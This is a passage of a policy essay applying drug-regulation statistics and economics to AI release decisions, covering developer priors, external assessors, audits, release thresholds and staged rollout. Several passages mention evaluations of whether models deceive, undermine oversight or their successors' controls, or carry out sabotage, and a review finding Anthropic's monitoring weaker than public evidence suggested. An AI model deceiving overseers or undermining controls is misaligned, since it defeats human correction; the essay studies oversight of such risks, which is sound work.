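Economists have studied a related problem, in which a regulator must decide whether to approve a product that its sponsor understands better than the regulator does. Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, shows that the regulator can sometimes discourage bad applications without learning the sponsor's prior. A sponsor that knows its drug is useless will pay for a trial if the chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the trial's cost. The regulator can remove this incentive by setting the type I error rate no higher than the cost divided by the profit. Tetenov estimates this ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, a much looser limit than the customary 2.5%.

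AI evaluations are cheap relative to the value of a release, so they do less to deter developers from testing models that are over the limit. Suppose each test task costs $1,000 and a release is worth $1 billion. The 10,000-task test costs $10 million, or 1% of the release's value, and a model at the limit passes it 90% of the time. A developer that knew its model was slightly over the limit would therefore pay for the test. Deterring that developer would take a test of about 175,000 tasks, which would cost $175 million. A model at the limit would pass it about 17% of the time.

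*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) develops a similar idea, in which the sponsor's reward depends on the strength of its evidence. The regulator sets the rewards so that a sponsor with an ineffective drug cannot expect to profit. In the AI example, a developer whose model passed 10,000 tasks could earn at most $11 million, which is the test's cost divided by the 90% chance that a model at the limit would pass. After passing 300,000 tasks, it could earn up to $6 billion. A regulator might apply this by allowing more users as the evidence grows stronger.

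Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask who should have authority when one party pays for research and another rules on the result. They find that giving authority to the party doing the research is best for society if the research is expensive enough. This could justify letting developers make their own release decisions, but the case is weak when testing costs little compared with the revenue at stake and most of the potential harm falls on outsiders.

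This kind of deterrence works on developers that know their model is unsafe. A developer that sincerely overestimates its model's safety will pay for the test and apply anyway because it expects to pass, so someone still has to examine its reasons for believing the model is safe.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's reasons. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company provided redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. The review closest to an audit of a prior is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

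The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes but did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

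How long a prior remains usable depends on why the risk is low. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, and the next model gets similar training, the first model's record is some evidence about the second. If the first model is safe because it can't do much damage, its record loses its value as evidence once a more capable model arrives. Anthropic's assessment lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

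Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a review like theirs reaches a reassuring verdict on 95% of low-risk companies and 70% of high-risk ones. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low would be only 84% sure after the verdict. These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and doing so would require reviewing some companies known to be high-risk.

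Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who carefully checked the company's claims against the published evidence would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. The FDA's request for a list of excluded sources addresses this problem, although a developer may have good security reasons for not publishing the details.

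METR had much more access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

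### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside assessors to their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A developer's prior also draws on facts about those procedures, including how it trained the model and how well its monitoring works.

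In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

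OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these projects, which are shown here beside METR's work at Anthropic:

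| Assessor | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic's risk assessments | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with scoped access | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Apollo publishes reports and may explain the limits of its work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
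| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce reports to OpenAI and the public; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Transluce's project could help assess the chance that tests are unrepresentative, which limits how confident a developer can be. Apollo's related project examines whether training encourages models to undermine oversight and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Neither project appears to check a numerical prior, and neither company has published such a prior for catastrophic harm.

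OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. An assessor with a fixed scope can test the evidence it is shown, but it would need wider access to find out what the company left out.

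An assessor's right to disclose the limits on its work is therefore valuable. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. Readers can discount a conclusion appropriately only if the assessor is allowed to tell them that it could not see the training data, or that the conclusion depends on something it cannot publish.

### Audits under the White House accord and Illinois law

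Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to hire them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what those standards require.

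Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Developers release new models several times a year, so an annual audit may come too late for any particular model, but auditors could examine how a company forms its priors and whether its earlier ones proved accurate.

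How much either kind of audit reveals will depend on what the companies show the auditor. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without learning whether its beliefs about the risk are reasonable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

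For some risks, a developer could already state a prior that can be audited. Before testing, it could state that it is 94.5% sure its model will wipe a customer's data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, list the evidence for and against, and agree on what it will do if the model fails once in the next 10,000 tasks. For loss of control, it would first have to say what counts as a failure and which test could reveal one.

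## From a probability to a decision to release

Even if an auditor has examined a developer's prior and everyone accepts the resulting probability that the model is safe, someone still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to release the model. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be and who would bear the consequences, so a threshold that suits the developer may not suit the public.

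### How sponsors use the metric

Drug companies combine the probability of success with money to get a project's expected net present value (eNPV). Net present value is what future income or spending is worth today. Hampson and colleagues give the approximate formula:

eNPV = PoS × NPV(rewards) − NPV(costs)

Their heart drug had a 38% probability of success. If Phase III cost $200 million and a successful drug earned $1 billion, the eNPV would be 0.38 × $1,000 million − $200 million, or $180 million, and the company should run the trial. The trial would break even at a probability of 20%. Companies also use the eNPV to choose a trial's size and the dose to test.

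The reward in this formula is the company's income. A useless drug that passes by luck earns that income too, at least for a while, and harm to patients counts only if it costs the company money. This is tolerable in drug development because the regulator protects patients.

An AI developer using the same formula would have a reason to prefer weak tests. Suppose a release costs $50 million and earns $1 billion if the model passes its evaluation. In the earlier example with safe and unsafe models, the developer's probability of success was 91.8% with the original test and 98.6% with the weaker one. The weaker test would raise the eNPV from about $868 million to $936 million.

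A company can account for some harms by changing its definition of success. Saint-Hilary, Robert and Gasparini, in *Decision-making in drug development using a composite definition of success*, require a trial to show a significant effect, an effect large enough to matter, and a better balance of benefits and risks than the comparison treatment. They score each treatment on several benefits and side effects, then add up the scores using weights the decision-makers supply. Data on rare and long-term harms usually don't exist yet when the company has to decide, so their method leaves out these harms, which may be the ones that matter most for an AI release.

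### How sure is sure enough?

Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if it is safe, and H the harm of releasing it if it is unsafe, both compared with not releasing it. If p is the posterior probability that the model is safe, the expected value of a release is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when

p > H / (B + H)

If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the threshold is 100/101, or 99.0%. After its model passed the original test, the developer in the earlier example was 98.4% sure that the model was safe, so it should not release the model. On average, the release would do 0.65B more harm than good.

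Now suppose the developer gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Its own threshold is 10/11, or 90.9%, so it releases the model. Its calculations are correct and it may well be right about the probability, but the public bears most of the loss if the model turns out to be unsafe.

The gap depends on how the developer's share of the harm compares with its share of the benefit. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm and received a tenth of the benefit would have the same 99.0% threshold as society. Users of a popular model probably get much of its benefit, so the real gap may be smaller than in the example.

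The rule is easier to apply to a planned test when written in odds:

prior odds of safety × (pass rate of safe models / pass rate of unsafe models) > H / B

The developer starts at odds of 19 to 1 that the model is safe and needs odds of 100 to 1 to release it. If safe models pass the test 95% of the time, a pass is enough only if fewer than 18% of unsafe models also pass. A critic who starts at even odds needs a test that fewer than 1% of unsafe models pass.

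Making the developer pay for all the harm would raise its threshold to 99.0%, but the developer would still compare that threshold with its own posterior. A developer that was 99% sure of its model before the original test would be 99.7% sure afterwards and would release the model.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same problem in a more general economic model. Liability for actual harm leads to the socially best decisions if developers and society have the same beliefs, but not if developers are more optimistic. A tax on expected harm could correct for their optimism, but only if the regulator knew what they believed. Asking them would not work, because pessimists would be taxed less, so developers would gain by pretending to be pessimistic.

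### What waiting costs

Withholding a safe model is a loss too. It could delay a medical discovery, for example, or leave defenders without a tool for finding security flaws. The rule counts this loss as B, but a regulator that looks only at accidents may overlook it.

Yang and colleagues measure this kind of mistake with the false omission rate, the share of failed trials in which the treatment actually works. When they redesigned the heart-attack trial so that only 1% of successes would be mistakes, the false omission rate was 45.3%. In the AI example, the developer believes that 475 of the 825 models that fail the original test are safe, a false omission rate of 58%.

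A developer can usually delay a release to test the model further. Suppose the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit but allow a second, independent test as good as the first. If the developer released the model only after it passed again, the expected value to society would be about 0.35B, compared with a loss of 0.65B from immediate release. But a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would value the delayed release at 0.79B and the immediate one at 0.82B, so it would skip the second test even though the test is clearly worthwhile for everyone else.

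Economists disagree about whether uncertainty favours waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier models. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, which is a reason to delay. In Gans (2024), society learns by using the technology, which can justify spreading it faster if the decision is reversible.

Competition complicates the calculation further, as Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally implies. If competitors' models would cause 90% of the harm anyway, this release adds only 10B of harm instead of 100B, and the threshold falls to 90.9%. But competitors' models may also provide most of the benefit, so a developer that subtracts their harm has to subtract their benefit too. If 90% of the benefit would come anyway, the threshold returns to 99.0%.

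### Putting a number on a catastrophe

The rule needs only the ratio of harm to benefit, but for a catastrophe nobody knows even that within a factor of ten.

| Harm divided by benefit | Required probability of safety | Largest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,001 |

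Testing cannot support the last two rows. In the earlier example of tests with a 10% chance of being unrepresentative, no number of clean results could raise confidence above 95%. Confidence of 95% would justify a release only if the harm were at most 19 times the benefit.

An unlikely case can also account for most of the average harm. Suppose an unsafe model has a 99% chance of doing harm worth 10B and a 1% chance of doing harm worth 10,000B. The average is about 110B, and 91% of it comes from the unlikely case. An assessor who thought that case ten times less likely would put the average at about 20B. Two assessors who differed only on that probability would therefore disagree about the release.

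Insurers normally price losses of this kind, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies. Some people would also reject the calculation when the possible loss is human extinction, because they don't think any commercial benefit could compensate for it.

A developer that releases a model when it is 98.4% sure the model is safe is acting as if the harm were at most about 60 times the benefit, even if it has refused to estimate the harm. Critics can ask whether the developer accepts that ratio, which may be easier to discuss than the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

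Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether the benefits justify the risks. The company's February risk report has a chapter on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company. These include especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. They are benefits of the company's whole strategy, so they don't give a value of B for one model.

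Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also said it had no plan to release a more powerful internal model. The labels show that the estimate rose, but not by how much. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, for example, the largest harm at which a release would still be justified would have fallen from about 1,000 times the benefit to about 100 times.

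### Error rates, capability thresholds and safety cases

The FDA describes three ways to set a success criterion, and AI developers mostly use two others. Only some of these five methods require a numerical prior.

| Criterion | What people fix in advance | Numerical prior | Where the losses enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | How often a bad product may pass | Not needed | In the choice of rate |
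| Posterior threshold | How sure one must be after the data | Stated | In the choice of threshold |
| Expected loss | The cost of each kind of mistake | Stated | Stated directly |
| Capability threshold | Which abilities call for stronger safeguards | Not needed if tests clearly rule out the ability, otherwise unstated | In the choice of abilities |
| Safety case | Which claims the argument must support | Usually unstated | In words such as "strong" |

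A fixed error rate needs no prior because it depends only on how a bad product would perform. When harm is rare, keeping the error rate low takes a lot of data. The developer would need about 369,000 clean tasks to hold it to 2.5%, as calculated earlier. The error rate also doesn't measure what share of the products that pass are bad.

A posterior threshold answers that question if the prior is right. The FDA and the sponsor judge case by case whether the remaining chance that a drug is ineffective is small enough. The expected-loss approach makes this judgement explicit by assigning one loss to approving an ineffective drug and another to rejecting an effective one. It can also account for side effects, the seriousness of the disease and whether other treatments exist. The release rule above is a simple version of this approach.

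The three can be used together. Yang and colleagues point out that a sponsor that derives its threshold from costs will almost always still have to show that its error rates are acceptable. An AI developer could likewise use the release rule to choose a threshold and then report how often unsafe models would pass.

The choice of threshold can also affect which products companies submit, so a threshold that works well for today's applicants may work badly once companies adapt to it. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that balances wrong approvals against wrong rejections while expecting applicants to maximise their profits.

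A developer using capability thresholds doesn't need a prior when the evidence is clear. If a model fails the easiest steps of making a biological weapon even when experts try to draw out its full ability, nobody needs to estimate how often users would misuse that ability. The decision is harder when a model does well on the tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy could no longer show a limit to what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold. Their answers served much the same purpose as an expert prior, but without a stated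 probability.

Once a model is above a threshold, the developer has to judge its safeguards, often with a structured argument called a safety case. For example, the April version of Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument can rest largely on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably also need evidence about monitoring, restrictions on the models' access, and whether the models are inclined to deceive people.

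Such an argument has the advantage that it can combine evidence that doesn't fit into one statistical model. But it still depends on an unstated prior, because someone has to judge how likely each claim is to be true. If a case depends on four independent claims and each is 99% likely, the probability that all four are true is about 96%, which is below the 99.0% threshold. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

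### Where the metric could help

The probability of success can help a developer choose among planned evaluations if it first checks what each result would change. Here are three possible tests, judged with the developer's 95% prior and a harm of 100 times the benefit:

| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Marginal probability of success | Probability of safety after a pass | Expected value to society |
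|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 99% | 90% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 0 |
| Original | 95% | 30% | 91.8% | 98.4% | 0 |
| Stricter | 95% | 2.5% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 0.78B |

The weaker and original tests have no value for this decision, because the model should stay unreleased whatever their results. Only the stricter test can justify a release. Ranking the three tests by marginal probability of success puts them in exactly the wrong order, but the metric becomes useful once the developer has discarded the tests that can't change the decision. The developer can then weigh the stricter test's 90.4% chance of a pass against its cost.

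The last column is a form of eNPV that includes the harm to others:

Pr(pass and safe) × B − Pr(pass and unsafe) × H

A developer or regulator can subtract the cost of each test and choose the one with the highest value.

A developer could also use the metric to forecast an outside assessor's verdict. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% prior and wants to be 99.0% sure. One pass on the stricter test would leave the assessor only 97.4% sure, but two independent passes would raise this to 99.9%. Under the developer's own prior, the chance of two passes is 85.7%. Knowing this in advance would help the developer set a launch date and a testing budget.

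Forecasts of verdicts are also much easier to score than forecasts of catastrophes. Anthropic's policy is to ask external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report, so a developer could check several times a year whether it had predicted their conclusions correctly. The developer shouldn't choose the reviewers alone, because it could improve its score by picking ones who usually agree with it. Anthropic's policy requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewers.

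A developer's spending can reveal its forecast even if it doesn't publish one. If testing costs $300 million and a release is worth $1 billion, a profit-seeking developer will pay for the test only if it thinks it has at least a 30% chance of passing. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator could design a testing procedure to learn about a company's prior from such choices, since the company might give a false answer if asked. For an AI release, though, the choice reflects the developer's confidence in passing, which may be high because the test is weak.

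### A staged release with two priors

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator should either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to widen the release or withdraw the model. In their model, this produces the best outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs, without the regulator having to know what the developer believes. The quality of the policy therefore depends on how accurate the regulator's beliefs are. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The paper also cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks.

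A limited first stage can be worthwhile even if that stage does more harm than good on average. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which is 98.4% likely to be safe and would do harm equal to 100 times the benefit if unsafe, first releases it to 1% of users. Suppose also that this stage has an 80% chance of revealing the problem if the model is unsafe. If benefit and harm are both proportional to the number of users, the first stage has an expected net harm of about 0.007B. With a wider release only after a clean first stage, the whole plan has an expected net benefit of about 0.64B, whereas an immediate general release has an expected net harm of 0.65B.

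This depends on the harm growing with the number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. If one early user could cause the entire catastrophe, the staged plan would also lose 0.65B. They also assume that the developer can withdraw the model and stop the harm.

For harms that do grow with use, such as an agent wiping customers' data, a developer could release a model in stages with an independent assessor:

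1. Before testing, the developer and the assessor agree on what counts as a serious failure, and each submits a prior. The developer's is the earlier one, worth about 290,000 clean tasks. The assessor counts each of those as a tenth of a task.
2. They fix a criterion for each stage. The assessor must be at least 30% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 to open the first stage, 50% sure to open the second, and 95% sure to allow a general release.
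3. The developer runs 10,000 test tasks. Both parties then publish the probability that the first stage will be free of serious failures, and they do the same before the second.
4. Customers who have agreed to take part use the model for 50,000 tasks in the first stage and 220,000 in the second.
5. Any serious failure pauses the release until the assessor's criterion is met again. If confidence falls below 50% even under the developer's prior, the developer withdraws the model.

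The 95% criterion follows from the release rule if the harm is 19 times the benefit. The 30% and 50% criteria are judgements about how much harm a small stage may do. The FDA likewise wants sponsors to specify a criterion for each interim decision in a trial. It also suggests that a sceptical prior can keep sponsors from declaring success too early, and an enthusiastic prior can keep them from abandoning a trial too early. In this procedure, the assessor's prior serves as the sceptical one and the developer's as the enthusiastic one.

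If no serious failures occur, the figures develop as follows:

| | After testing | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks so far | 10,000 | 60,000 | 280,000 |
| Developer's confidence | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Assessor's confidence | 32% | 59% | 95.4% |
| Developer's forecast of a clean next stage | 86% | 61% | – |
| Assessor's forecast of a clean next stage | 44% | 29% | – |

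Outsiders can use the forecasts to compare the two priors. The developer gives a 53% chance that both stages will be clean and the assessor gives 13%, so a clean record would favour the developer's prior by about four to one. If the first stage produced one serious failure, the assessor's confidence would fall to 22%, while the developer's would still be 86%. The assessor would then need about 445,000 clean tasks in total to become 95% sure, instead of 271,000. If that stage produced three failures, the developer's confidence would fall to 46% and the developer would have to withdraw the model.

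If 1,000 customers each gave the model ten tasks a day, both stages would take 27 days. That is a modest delay, but some harms take longer to appear, and a month of clean results would be weak evidence against them. Early customers may also use the model differently from the general public, and attackers may wait until anyone can get access. The assessor could require another check after general release, but by then many people would be exposed.

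The assessor's prior is no better tested than the developer's. An assessor who expects more blame for an accident than for a delay may also choose a harsher discount than the evidence supports. The procedure is strict even on good models, because the developer's own estimate gives an almost even chance that a serious failure will interrupt the release.

Finally, someone must be able to enforce the pauses. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies a regulator that uses trial results to decide how widely a company may market a treatment, under terms both sides accept before the data come in. An AI developer could voluntarily sign a similar contract with an assessor, but without a law or a large penalty to enforce it, the developer could abandon it when a competitor released a better model.
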